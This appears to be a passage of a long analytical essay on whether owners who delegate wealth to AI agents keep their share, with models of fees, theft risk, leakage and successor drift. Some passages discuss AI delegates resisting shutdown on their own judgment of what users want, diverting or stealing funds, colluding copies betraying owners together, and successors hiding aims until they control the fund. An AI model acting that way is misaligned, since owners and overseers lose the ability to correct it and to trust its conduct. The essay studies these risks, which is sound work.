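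He traced the difficulty to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In Christiano's proposals, a corrigible AI attends to its user's short-term preferences and doesn't pursue a grand plan of its own on the user's behalf. This makes it safer, but Wei Dai thought it would also make the AI less competitive, partly because people can't understand a superhuman rival's subtlest strategies well enough to ask for something similar.

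Christiano replied that short-term preferences can be broader than instructions like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The user could say "Make me money" and ask to stay in control of the company and its profits, or better still, tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An owner can give that instruction without a long-term plan, but the delegate has to plan as far ahead as any rival to carry it out.

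Wei Dai suspected Christiano of claiming the safety of one kind of AI and the competitiveness of another. In earlier writing, Christiano had described an AI that learns small goals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI might be safe, but it wouldn't outmanoeuvre a rival. An AI told to acquire influence might compete well but be much harder to keep safe. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only steps in training, and that the AI people actually used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources will prove useful would be as good as any unaligned AI's.

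He also explained that by preferences he meant what users would want on reflection, not whatever they happened to say. Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked whether an AI that served short-term preferences would give people junk food, which they enjoy and avoid only because of its later effects. Christiano said it wouldn't, because people judge what happens soon partly by what it leads to. The short-term preferences he had in mind were mostly for control, knowledge and resources.

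This makes the delegate more competitive, but it gives the owner's actual instructions less authority. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might resist being switched off because it had decided that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that reflective preferences and corrigibility could conflict, and said that people might want to enforce corrigibility anyway as a safeguard. In the family's case, a manager who refuses to sell stock for a grandson's yacht because the family would regret it may protect the family's share of wealth better than one who obeys, but the family would find that manager much harder to dismiss.

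They also disagreed about what happens if the user fails to see that something is valuable, such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano said that even a delegate that knew nothing about its user's aims could look for strategies that help with many different long-term goals, and that if the user expected rivals' resources to be more useful, the delegate would serve the user better by gathering the same ones. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may realise that the opponent keeps getting better positions but be able to respond only by handing every move to another AI that plays purely to win. Christiano had little time to continue, and they left the point unresolved.

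A satisfied owner can match a growth-seeking rival, but has to let the agent choose the investments. Giving up that choice is easier for a satisfied owner than for most people, because few of the investments affect anything the owner needs. The owner can still decide how much to withdraw and what the fortune is eventually for, but regularly vetoing the best investments would slow its growth.

### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

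Carlsmith's hardest case for the strategy-stealing assumption is a rival that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, unlike a paperclip maximiser, which gathers resources to make paperclips. He calls such values "locust-like", a term he came to regret when his audience questioned him.

He illustrates the problem with a race to settle space. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust-like rival might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. An owner who copied this strategy would destroy what made the race worth winning, and so would a paperclip maximiser. The same choice arises at every new galaxy, so an owner who preserves them falls behind each time.

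Owners can often avoid wasteful races by bargaining. Two countries that build up huge arsenals out of fear of each other would both be better off with small ones, and an owner and a paperclip maximiser would both gain by agreeing not to burn galaxies. They might fail to reach or enforce a deal, but both would prefer one to the race. A locust-like rival, however, prefers the race because it wants to burn resources. It may also enjoy building weapons, in which case it has no interest in disarmament.

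How much an owner loses to such a rival depends heavily on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought this was perhaps 80% likely to be true in space, and so put the expected loss from leaving locust-like rivals unchecked at about 20% of the future's value. Distances are so great that whoever arrives first can prepare defences with few resources, while an attacker has to send far more from far away. But the reader noted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. He also thought it maybe 40% likely that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Other readers challenged the 80% figure, which rests on a brief argument and no worked-out model.

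A little arithmetic shows why this matters to people with limited wants. Suppose that an attacker has to spend $D$ times as much as the owner has spent on defence. If the owner spends a fraction $f$ of a fortune on defence, an attacker can gain at most the remaining $1-f$ and has to spend $Df$. The attack doesn't pay if

$$f\geq\frac{1}{1+D}.$$

If attack costs 100 times as much as defence ($D = 100$), the owner needs to spend 1% of the fortune on defence. If they cost the same, the owner needs to spend half, and if attack is ten times cheaper, 91%. The rival's wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a rival who attacks only for gain has no more reason to attack after becoming a thousand times richer. But the owner may have to keep paying for new defences as weapons improve. And a rival who enjoys fighting, or wants the owner gone, may spend more on an attack than the fortune is worth.

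Defence also protects only what the owner already has. Unclaimed resources would still go to whoever reached them first, so a well-defended owner could keep the same absolute wealth while their share of total wealth fell.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require stopping locust-like agents from appearing or becoming powerful, perhaps by restricting growth, military power or the settlement of space. These remedies frighten him because an authority strong enough to enforce them could become tyrannical or stop all further progress. He also admits that the problem is a little contrived, since he can pick the worst rival from all possible value systems. Real competition may never produce a purely locust-like agent, but he worries that it still pushes agents to become more locust-like by rewarding those that come to value wealth and power for their own sake.

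### Scruples, threats and heirs

Less exotic rivals can also have advantages, such as a willingness to lie and steal. Carlsmith adds that the most competitive way to organise a society might involve exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but he thinks that is too little evidence that they will always win. Christiano says that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. The loss compounds if scruples lower the return every year, but not if they only rule out a single profitable fraud.

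Human owners also have bodies to protect. An AI that doesn't need people could threaten to release an engineered plague, and a delegate that wants to keep its owner alive can't make an equivalent threat. Christiano notes that the human side may sometimes have the advantage, because AI systems depend on complex infrastructure. The delegate may also need its owner alive to learn what the owner wants. A rival that can't harm the owner might manipulate them instead. People could protect themselves from manipulation by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would want to live that way.

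Threats are a special problem for satisfied owners. Christiano imagines a world in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, and the other 99% have no matching threat. If the family had $100 million and needed only $10 million, it should give in, because it could lose half and still have all it needs, whereas if it refused it might lose everything. The rival could then repeat the demand. After three such demands the family would have $12.5 million left, which is still enough. An owner with insatiable wants would mind each payment and have more reason to resist.

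A delegate could help here, because it needn't share the owner's willingness to settle. The family might tell it to refuse all threats, and make this known. But if a rival carried out a threat anyway, the family would suffer the disaster it most wanted to avoid. Christiano lists such commitments among the risky strategies that reckless agents can use and cautious ones can't. He doubts that recklessness gives a large advantage overall, since he thinks deliberate attempts to kill everyone are a greater danger than accidents.

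Carlsmith also suggests that agents who don't mind their values changing can save the cost of preventing it. If checking its successors costs a delegate 0.5% of the fortune every year, the fortune halves about every 139 years relative to that of a rival who doesn't check. Some satisfied owners could make a similar saving. Christiano contrasts a sixteenth-century noble who has very specific wishes for the future, and little chance of getting them, with one who thinks that later generations will be wiser and should have what they want. The second noble only needs to make sure that civilisation does nothing rash. Likewise, owners who are content to let their heirs decide can spend less on controlling what the fortune is for, as long as the heirs still own it.

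### When the rivals are companies and states

Giving everyone a loyal AI wouldn't make the contest equal. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Jan Kulveit asks whether personal AI representatives would prevent people from slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles. A paper he co-wrote had recommended developing such representatives, and he still thinks they would help. But corporations and states are agents too. For the sake of argument, he supposes that people now have 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%.

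Corporations and states with AI representatives can buy more computing power for them than most people can, and anyone who would deny them representatives has to explain why they would accept losing power. Kulveit compares a lawsuit against a large company today with one in which AI systems do all the thinking. The company can already afford better lawyers, but even its cleverest employee is human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal AI has no such chance against a far more powerful corporate one.

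Kulveit also argues that human brains suit people better than they suit companies. A company has to spread its thinking across many employees, who lose information, make slow decisions and fail to coordinate. AI would remove much of this handicap, since a company's AI systems could share information and work towards one set of goals. Even if regulators limited everyone to the same model, personal representatives would serve millions of people with different aims and might struggle to act together. He thinks people will need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful.

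One commenter on the post proposed a giant parliament run by the government, with an equally powerful AI for each citizen, and predicted that without such rules the advantage would go to people who started out rich and supervised their AI systems least. Another noted that even if only individuals had AI advisers, and all the advisers were equally intelligent, the richest people could use strategies that need a lot of capital and leave more than 99% of humanity behind. A more optimistic commenter replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. This commenter also thought people might escape a hostile economy by moving to space colonies, or live well without power, as pets do, if the AI systems cared about them.

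The most useful reply for owners came from a commenter who asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. Christiano had made a similar point in 2019, arguing that a company of 10,000 people uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. A company may compete with someone who has only a personal AI, but it works for its shareholders. The satisfied family could invest in the company with the strongest AI and benefit from that strength. This defence depends on shareholders keeping control of the company, so part of Kulveit's problem becomes a question of loyalty. The defence also doesn't help people who own no shares, or anyone whose rival is a state.

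Kulveit's argument doesn't establish how large the disadvantage would be. If a better AI wins slightly more in every negotiation, and its owner spends the gains on an even better one, the gap keeps growing. If extra computing power soon stops helping, a modest personal AI might be good enough. Kulveit says that researchers lack a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining, and that his group had to cut its own experiments to almost nothing for lack of funds.

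### What the owner's instructions can fix

Several of these handicaps don't come from having limited wants, because people who always wanted more but had the family's scruples, vulnerable bodies and AI would face them too. They would still have to protect themselves from plagues and manipulation, and their refusal to steal would still cost them money. A locust-like rival that used galaxies only as fuel would still outrun them if they wanted galaxies for anything else, and a state with a far better AI would still outwit theirs. No instruction to a delegate removes these problems, though wealthier owners can afford more protection. Christiano says that a large majority wouldn't have to copy its rivals to deal with these problems, since it could stop a minority from doing harm.

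The new owners would be less likely to divert money from growth, give away their surplus, yield to threats or veto profitable investments for a quiet life. Satisfied owners can avoid most of these losses by telling the delegate to reinvest everything above a fixed allowance, seek flexible influence and refuse threats. Apart from the risk that someone carries out a threat, they would lose little they care about, so even owners with no particular use for the money could reasonably give these instructions.

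A family that tells a delegate to keep growing its wealth has to keep to that instruction. If the family can cancel it at any time, the growth depends on the patience of every future heir. If not, the family has given up the power to correct the delegate, so it must be right about the delegate's loyalty from the start.

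## What fees, leakage and disloyalty cost the owner

A delegate can make its owner poorer without outright betrayal, by charging a fee, neglecting the work, or favouring investments that suit it better than they suit the owner. In 1776 Adam Smith compared company directors to "the stewards of a rich man", who easily excuse themselves from attending to small matters. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which gave economists their usual way of adding up such losses, opens with this passage.

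They define agency costs as the owner's spending on monitoring, plus the agent's spending on bonding, plus the residual loss. Monitoring includes budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching what the agent does. Bonding means the agent pays to guarantee that it won't harm the owner, or that the owner will be compensated if it does. The residual loss is what the owner still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the owner. Suppose the family with $100 million pays auditors $200,000 a year, its manager spends $50,000 on insurance against its own misconduct, and its remaining bad choices cost $250,000. The agency costs are then $500,000 a year, or 0.5% of the fortune. The family shouldn't try to eliminate the bad choices at any price, since another $300,000 of auditing would cost more than it could save.

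AI agents change the balance between these costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's scheme to them and lists obstacles to supervision. Nobody can write down an objective completely, the agent may rely on sources the owner never sees, and the owner learns what the agent bought but not why. Incentive pay, the standard remedy for human managers, "has no purchase". The owner can still limit the agent's powers. Wider powers save the owner time on reviews but allow more of the agent's actions to go wrong. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses the same economic theory and the common law of agency to analyse what AI agents may do to their users.

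### A yearly fee

Suppose that the owner's delegate earns the same return $r$ as a rival's and that neither owner spends anything. The owner's delegate keeps a fraction $f$ of the fund every year, and the rival pays nothing. The owner's wealth relative to the rival's is then

$$\frac{W_0e^{(r-f)t}}{W_0e^{rt}}=e^{-ft}.$$

The return cancels out of the owner's relative wealth, so a booming economy doesn't reduce the loss. A fee of 1% a year halves the owner's relative wealth in 69 years. A 5% fee does so in 14 years, and a 0.1% fee in almost 700.

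If the delegate invests its fees as well as it invests the owner's money, it builds a fortune of its own. With a fee of 1% a year, it is as rich as the owner after 69 years and has 63% of their combined wealth after a century. Human managers spend much of what they earn, which slows this down, but an AI system that could keep its fees might have very few expenses.

The form of the fee matters as much as its size. A manager who charges the family a flat $1 million a year also takes 1% of the fund in the first year. But if the charge never rises, it works like the family's own fixed spending and, at a 10% return, costs the family only a tenth of its relative wealth in the long run. An AI manager that the family runs at cost might come close to a flat charge, though a larger fund probably needs more computing. A manager who takes a share of the profits is more expensive when returns are high.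 Keeping 20% of the profits halves the owner's relative wealth in 35 years if the return is 10%, and in under nine years if it is 40%.

Diversion can take either form too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose owner decides how much capacity to give an AI agent but can't enforce how the agent uses it. The agent values the firm's expected profit and also its own score on an unauthorised task, which in the baseline model has a logarithmic form. A simplified version shows what this implies. If each unit of capacity adds $a$ to profit, and diverting $b$ units is worth $k\ln b$ to the agent, the agent diverts resources until $k/b=a$, or

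$$b=\frac{k}{a}.$$

This agent is disloyal for ever, but the amount it takes doesn't depend on the size of the firm, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the fund as the fund grows. The agent diverts more in bad years, when useful work adds less to profit. If a delegate's side interests grew in proportion to the fund, the owner would lose a constant percentage of it, and that loss would compound.

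### The risk that the delegate takes everything

Now suppose the delegate charges no fee but has a probability $p$ each year of stealing the whole fund. The chance that the owner still has the fund after $t$ years is $(1-p)^t$, which is close to $e^{-pt}$ when $p$ is small. Expected relative wealth therefore falls just as it does under a fee, by half in 69 years if the risk is 1% a year. This is only an average, because after 69 years half of these owners have kept pace with their rivals and the other half have nothing.

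An owner can reduce this gamble by dividing the money among several delegates. If ten delegates each hold a tenth of the fund and independently carry a 1% risk a year, the chance of losing everything within 69 years falls from one in two to about one in a thousand. The expected loss is still half, but it becomes more predictable, something like a regular fee. This helps people with limited wants much more than people who care about their share. A single surviving tenth of the family's fortune, $10 million earning 10%, would pay for everything the family buys.

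Ten copies of one AI model don't offer this protection. A flaw in the model or a change in the world that made one copy betray its owner would probably affect the others at the same time, so the chance of total loss goes back to one in two. If only half of each delegate's 1% annual risk comes from causes that affect all ten at once, the family still has a 29% chance of losing everything within 69 years, and hiring a hundred delegates wouldn't lower it.

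The benefit of spreading wealth among delegates also depends on a traitor being able to take only its own portion. With ten independent delegates, the chance that at least one betrays the family in a given year is nearly 10%. If that one could seize or destroy what the other nine hold, the family's expected relative wealth would halve in about seven years, and a single delegate would have been safer.

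The risk of theft may also change over time. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade as the family learns which managers to trust, the family has an 87% chance of never being robbed, however long it waits. But a good record justifies this confidence only if delegates that intend to steal would already have done so. A patient one might wait until the fund was larger or the owner's defences were weaker.

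The family should judge an audit by the sum of its fee and the remaining risk of betrayal. If auditing costs 0.2% of the fund a year and lowers the annual risk of betrayal from 1% to 0.3%, that sum falls from 1% to 0.5%, and expected relative wealth takes twice as long to halve.

### Leakage to newcomers

In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human owners would lose most of their share of a fast-growing AI economy even if they began with all the capital and nobody stole from them. Some of the value that new industries create always goes to people or agents other than those who finance them. If that value goes to AI agents that can hold property, the agents invest it and become owners themselves.

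Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the return on the original owners' capital that ends up with somebody else. If everyone reinvests, the owners' wealth grows at $(1-\lambda)r$ and total wealth at $r$. The owners' share therefore shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\lambda rt}$. After $n$ doublings of the economy, when $rt=n\ln 2$, this factor is

$$2^{-\lambda n}.$$

If 1% of the return leaks, the owner's share halves after 100 doublings, and at 50% it halves after two. A manager's cut of the profits has the same effect, since it is also a fraction of the return. Faster growth makes the loss happen sooner because each doubling takes less time.

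Years until the owner's relative wealth halves, if all returns are reinvested:

| What the owner loses | Wealth grows 3% a year | Wealth grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A flat charge, 1% of the fund in the first year | Never (settles at 0.67) | Never (settles at 0.97) |
| 1% of the fund every year | 69 | 69 |
| A 1% yearly risk of losing the fund (on average) | 69 | 69 |
| 1% of returns | 2,310 | 231 |
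| 20% of returns | 116 | 12 |
| 50% of returns | 46 | 5 |

Millidge argues that if 1% of value leaks to newcomers in one round, they make up 1% of the owners in the next, and the original owners' share keeps shrinking by the same proportion. He concludes that only owners who capture 100% of new value can keep their position. Read literally, his argument implies that the original owners keep 99% of their share each round and are down to half after 69 rounds. That is faster than the 100 doublings in the formula because 1% of everything leaks each round, not just 1% of the return. He doesn't say how long a round lasts.

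His version also assumes that nothing flows back. If the newcomers in turn lose a fraction $\mu$ of their returns to the original owners, who might rent them land or lend them money, the owners' share settles at

$$\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

If the original owners and the newcomers each lose 1% to the other, the original owners keep half of all wealth forever. If the newcomers lose 4% while the owners still lose 1%, the owners keep 80%. If the newcomers instead received exactly 1% of all new wealth, regardless of whose capital produced it, the original owners' share would approach 99% and stay there. Leakage drives the owners' share to zero only if the newcomers keep the full return on their own capital and continue to take a share of the return on everyone else's.

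Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value in today's economy, but he offers no measurement, and his main historical example is the decline of landed aristocrats. Much of the value they don't capture goes to talented people, whom investors can't own. A founder keeps a large stake in a successful company partly because nobody can buy the founder. Trammell and Patel expect that to change if the best entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing owners can buy. One reader of Millidge's essay similarly compared loyal AI to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them.

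Even loyal agents wouldn't stop every leak, because owners also trade with strangers. Millidge's explanation is that owners seldom know how much a new venture is worth to the people running it. Suppose an owner controls sites that three ventures need, and a site is worth 10 to the first, 20 to the second and 30 to the third. If the owner knew these values, they could charge each venture the full amount and collect 60. An owner who has to set a single price does best by charging 20. Two ventures accept and pay 40 in total, and the third venture keeps a surplus of 10. The owner therefore misses a fifth of the gains from these deals, even though no agent was disloyal. New industries are hard to predict, so Millidge expects the leak to be largest where growth is fastest. A clever delegate could estimate the values better, but the ventures might have equally clever advisers helping them hide what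 they know.

### Buying the whole market and controlling the managers

Millidge argues that nobody can buy a small piece of everything, which would spare an owner from guessing which industries will grow. Index funds hold large established companies, but most growth in a period of upheaval comes from small new ones. Many of these need little outside money because they can grow by reinvesting their profits, so their founders have no reason to sell shares cheaply. An investor who reaches them through a pension fund and a venture capital fund also pays fees at each step.

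An index investor misses a new company's growth before it sells shares to the public but can share in the growth after that, so owners lose only part of it this way. If such companies create 20% of all new wealth before outsiders can buy in, and their founders keep half of it, the leak is 10% of new wealth, and the original owners' share halves after ten doublings of total wealth. The loss compounds because each new generation of companies repeats it.

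The size of the leak probably depends on how much capital new industries need. Someone who wants to build a chip factory has to raise enormous sums and give investors good terms. A software business that one AI agent could start with a few thousand dollars is much closer to Millidge's case. Established conglomerates might also take over each new market as it opens, particularly if AI managers can run a huge firm without becoming slow or careless. Owners who held shares in those conglomerates would then lose little.

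He also doubts that owning a company gives investors much control over it. Managers know the business and give it all their attention, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. In his view, ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses, and AI managers that think faster and coordinate better would weaken even that protection. People could then lose control of the economy well before they lost legal title to it.

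Fama and Jensen (1983) give a reason for more confidence. Large companies, financial mutuals and nonprofit organisations have all survived even though the people who make decisions don't bear most of the risk. They hypothesise that such organisations separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. For example, a manager can propose an acquisition, but a board has to approve it. If they are right, the family doesn't need to understand every investment as long as someone else, who gains nothing from approving bad ones, checks them.

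These organisations have survived, so their agency costs are bearable, but the costs may still be large enough to compound over centuries. Separating managing from checking also depends on the checkers being able to follow what the managers are doing. AI may make it ever cheaper to carry out business decisions, while people's hours for checking them stay limited. The family would then have to check a shrinking fraction of its manager's work or let another AI system do the checking. If that system is a copy of the one doing the managing, the family hasn't really separated the two jobs.

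### What economists know about cleverer agents

Paul Christiano has described how people might gradually lose influence to AI. Systems would pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profit, instead of what people want, and some would come to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency gives no support for losses on the scale Christiano feared.

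Hanson's argument is based on agency rents, the extra income that agents can earn because their employers can't see everything they know and do. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the activity. If people got twice as much from their AI agents, the agents' gains and the potential value people lose would also roughly double. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, and the rents in these models are typically modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse when the candidates are more capable.

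His scaling rule is reassuring about the owner's absolute wealth but not about the owner's share of total wealth. If rents stay at 2% of the fund a year as it grows, they amount to a permanent 2% fee, which halves the owner's relative wealth every 35 years. The young monarch could therefore become richer every year and still end up owning a tiny part of the kingdom.

Christiano drew this distinction when Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted him for their 2020 review of what people can learn about AI from principal-agent models. He didn't think his scenario required unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would enrich AI systems as a group, and humans, until then the only superpower, would face a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms. People would become worse off in absolute terms only if the competition led to conflict, but they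 also care about their share of influence over the future.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing models are compatible with AI agents earning rents, but that these models give little indication of how large the rents would be and none of what the agents would later do with them. More complex tasks and weaker monitoring tend to raise rents. Competition lowers them, and AI agents may face a lot of it because they are so easy to copy. Wei Dai asked why an agent would earn any rent if others could underbid it, and pointed to a standard model in which it earns none. Carlier and Davidson accepted the correction and changed their claim from agents "will" earn rents to agents "could" earn them. They still thought it very plausible that AI agents would earn some, because eliminating rents requires something close to perfect competition.

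Carlier and Davidson also found gaps in the models. Nearly all assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett explained to them how easily this assumption can fail. Suppose somebody rewards an AI system for lowering carbon dioxide levels and expects it to capture carbon. If the system knows of a chemical reaction that also works but would kill everyone, it has an incentive to use that reaction. Economists seldom write such models down because the conclusion follows so directly from the principal's ignorance. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts.

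Hanson answered that the same complaint applies to any theory's assumptions. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and a simple model can still be useful, as supply and demand shows. He placed the burden of proof on those who think AI is radically different. That seems fair for AI agents of roughly human ability, but evidence about shareholders and executives is a weak guide to what a vastly more capable manager could extract from the family. Neither side has an estimate of the fee $f$, and over centuries the difference between 0.1% and 2% largely determines how much the family keeps.

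Competition may also work against the owner's other safeguards. The cheapest way to keep rents low is to let many copies of a good model bid for the job. But Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as one factor that makes agency problems harder, and copies of one model might coordinate very easily. The family could pay almost nothing in fees and still face the risk that all its managers betray it together.

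### When a misaligned delegate is still worth hiring

An owner may be right to hire an agent even knowing that its aims differ somewhat from the owner's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for an owner who is unsure about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach (the options it has that the owner lacks).

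There is a proof that an owner who would let an agent make any decision in a sufficiently rich range must expect to agree with it almost completely. If the owner learned what the agent believes and wants, they would have to adopt its preferences between every pair of actions. Few real agents deserve that much trust, but delegating a limited kind of decision requires much less, because the agent's knowledge or reach can make up for its bias.

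In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. If Bob decides for her, he can first rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box, but he is biased. Half the time he values the contents at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less. Without the bias, his extra knowledge would raise Alice's average to 2.33. With it, her average is 1.92, slightly less than she gets on her own.

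A second example is meant to show that hiring a misaligned expert can pay even after a fee, but it is less convincing. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice on her own would leave it shut. Bob dislikes risk more than she does, can again rule out one value, and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him, but their scoring method counts an avoided loss as a gain. In plain money, Bob's choices earn Alice about $23 on average before the fee. Even if he charges only when he opens the box, which he does half the time, she pays $25 on average and would be about $2 better off leaving it shut. Their general point still holds, since a slightly smaller fee would make Bob worth hiring.

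The case for delegation is strongest when the agent has options that the owner lacks. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can use only three boxes, while Bob can use those and two more, both good. Her average is 0.67 a box and his is 1.90, so she should accept any fee below 1.23. For the family, the extra boxes might be private companies that accept only very large investors, or deals that close within seconds.

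All these comparisons are with what the owner could do alone. A family that would earn 4% by managing its own money should clearly hire a delegate that earns 10% and keeps three percentage points, leaving the family 7%. But the family's wealth will still halve every 23 years relative to that of a rival who gets the full 10%. Its share of total wealth can therefore shrink toward zero even when hiring the delegate is its best option.

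The distinction between limited and universal delegation is also hard to maintain in a growing fund. A manager needs only limited powers to pick shares, but if it goes on to found companies and negotiate with governments, it makes almost every kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues model a single choice to delegate. They leave for future work sequences of decisions, in which an agent might use its early gains to escape later limits.

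### Why cheaper advice can concentrate wealth

*Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) shows how cheap AI advice could hurt owners with modest fortunes in the long run, even if it lowers their fees. The paper starts from the premise that a good investment plan takes the same effort whether it covers $1 million or $1 billion. If full-time management adds five percentage points to the return, it earns a billionaire another $50 million a year, but someone with $10,000 gains only $500 and would do better to take a job.

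In the model, households are equally patient and differ only in their initial wealth. Each divides its time between working for a wage and managing its own capital. A household that spends a fraction $e$ of its time on management earns a return of $p(e)R$ on its capital, where $R$ is the return on perfectly managed capital and $p(e)$ rises to 1 for full-time managers. Rich households manage full time and keep accumulating, which lowers $R$ until they are willing only to maintain their wealth. Part-time investors, who earn less than $R$, then run down their capital, as the less patient households do in Becker's economy. This leaves a small class of full-time capitalists and a majority who own nothing.

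Better advice for part-time investors narrows the gap between their returns and those of full-time investors, but doesn't close it. It also raises the fortune needed to make full-time management worthwhile. Someone who gives up a $100,000 wage to earn five percentage points more needs at least $2 million to break even. If the gain is only half a point, they need $20 million. Smaller capitalists drop out, and because the economy still needs as much capital per worker, the few who remain hold larger fortunes. Best and Dogra find that cheaper fund managers have the same effect. As the cost of using one approaches zero, the wealth gap between workers and the poorest capitalist grows without limit.

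The result changes abruptly if the cost reaches zero. Everyone then earns the same return without effort, and the model becomes the standard one, in which any division of wealth can last as long as the total amount of capital is right. So perfect AI managers at no cost would preserve the existing division, while almost perfect ones would eventually destroy it. This could take a very long time, since a gap of 0.1 percentage points in returns takes about seven centuries to halve an owner's relative wealth.

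Best and Dogra are cautious about applying this to actual economies. Fees on American share funds fell from over 2% of assets in 1980 to about 1% in 2007 while wealth inequality rose, but other rich countries had similar innovations without the same rise. They say they can't rule out a fall in inequality in the short term. Their model also assumes that nobody can sell an investment plan, which may not describe AI advice well. Its part-time investors lose their capital because they choose to spend it when the return is low. Satisfied owners who kept reinvesting would fall behind only at the rate of the gap.

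Equality would not last in this economy either if everyone left their money unmanaged. An equal division can sometimes persist, but if even a few people become rich enough to manage their money full time, they accumulate more, push down the return and tempt everyone else to spend. Best and Dogra favour putting a small number of people in charge of capital for the whole of society and paying most of the income to the workers, as a social wealth fund could. People with limited wants therefore do better to delegate together, since a good plan costs about the same however many people share it.

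### Delegates that choose their successors

A fund that lasts for centuries will have many managers, and an owner who has stopped paying attention may let each one appoint the next. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, because managers can't perfectly control their subordinates either. If money passes through three layers of agents and each keeps 10% of the returns that reach it, the owner gets about 73%. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that delegate to one another. An AI system that delegates work may know as little about what its agent is doing as a human owner would.

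Small differences between one delegate and the next can do more damage than a steady leak. Suppose that the economy doubles every 23 years, that the fund changes managers once in each doubling, and that each manager diverts one percentage point more of the returns than its predecessor, starting at 1%. After $n$ doublings the diverted fractions add up to about $0.005n^2$, so the owner's relative wealth is

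$$2^{-0.005n^2}.$$

Relative wealth halves after about 14 doublings, or 320 years, compared with 100 doublings if the leak had stayed at 1%. It halves much sooner when agents are replaced more often. Human trustees might serve for decades, but an owner could replace an AI model every year. With the same one-point change at each annual handover, relative wealth halves in 68 years.

This assumes that every handover shifts the delegate's aims in the same direction. If successors differ from their predecessors at random, many of the shifts cancel out, and after 100 handovers a typical delegate would be about ten steps from the original aims rather than a hundred. But there are reasons to expect the shifts to be biased. A delegate that wants to keep part of the returns has a reason to appoint a successor that will let it, and an owner who always gives more money to the fastest-growing fund may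 favour managers that hide risks or hold back payments.

The owner can limit drift by comparing each new delegate with the original instructions, not just with the previous delegate. Suppose that every handover adds one percentage point to the diverted fraction, but a review before each handover removes half of the accumulated diversion. The diverted fraction then never exceeds 2%, and with one handover per doubling, relative wealth takes about 50 doublings to halve. Under Fama and Jensen's separation of powers, the current delegate could propose a successor and somebody else could approve it.

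A reviewer can detect a change in aims only if it affects an agent's behavior. A successor that secretly had other aims could follow the original instructions perfectly until it controlled enough of the fund to stop following them. Until then, the family's records would show no drift, and the reviewer would have approved every appointment.

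## How landowners, dynasties and rentier states have fared

British landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's capital and control of Parliament. Hardly anyone was better placed to benefit, since factories, canals and railways needed huge investments and landowners had the money. Yet over the next two centuries they lost their dominance of both capital and Parliament, mostly without violence. Millidge offers them as a warning to people who expect that owning the capital will keep them in control of an AI economy.

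In his account, the yield of a field was fairly predictable, so a landowner knew roughly what a farm tenant could afford and could charge nearly that much in rent. A factory could earn far more from the same acre, but the landowner had little idea how much more. Many landowners had sites to let and very few people knew how to run a factory, so the industrialists kept most of the gain and reinvested it.

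If this explanation is complete, landowners should have fallen behind as industry grew and farming declined. Records of what wealthy people left at death suggest that landowners fell behind later than that, and partly for other reasons.

### Landowners in an industrial economy

Many landowners profited from industry without running any of it. They generally owned the coal under their fields and collected a royalty on every ton that others mined. Railway companies had to buy land from them. The second Marquess of Bute paid for a dock at Cardiff, which opened in 1839, and the coal trade of south Wales then enriched his heirs. In London, the Grosvenor family, later Dukes of Westminster, let plots in Mayfair and Belgravia on long leases. Builders put up houses at their own expense, and when a lease expired, the house went to the family along with the land.

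Rubinstein's *Men of Property* found that the largest group of wealthy Victorians had made their money in commerce and finance, especially in the City of London, rather than from owning factories. He used probate records, which list what people leave when they die. Only 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839 left £100,000 or more, about one death in ten thousand, according to *Golden Dolly*, a London Review of Books review of Rubinstein's later directory of the rich.

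Probate records are a poor guide to landowners' total wealth, however. Many estates were under a legal settlement, which gave each heir the income but kept the property for the next generation. Until 1926, probate values left out settled land, which was often the larger part of a landowner's wealth.

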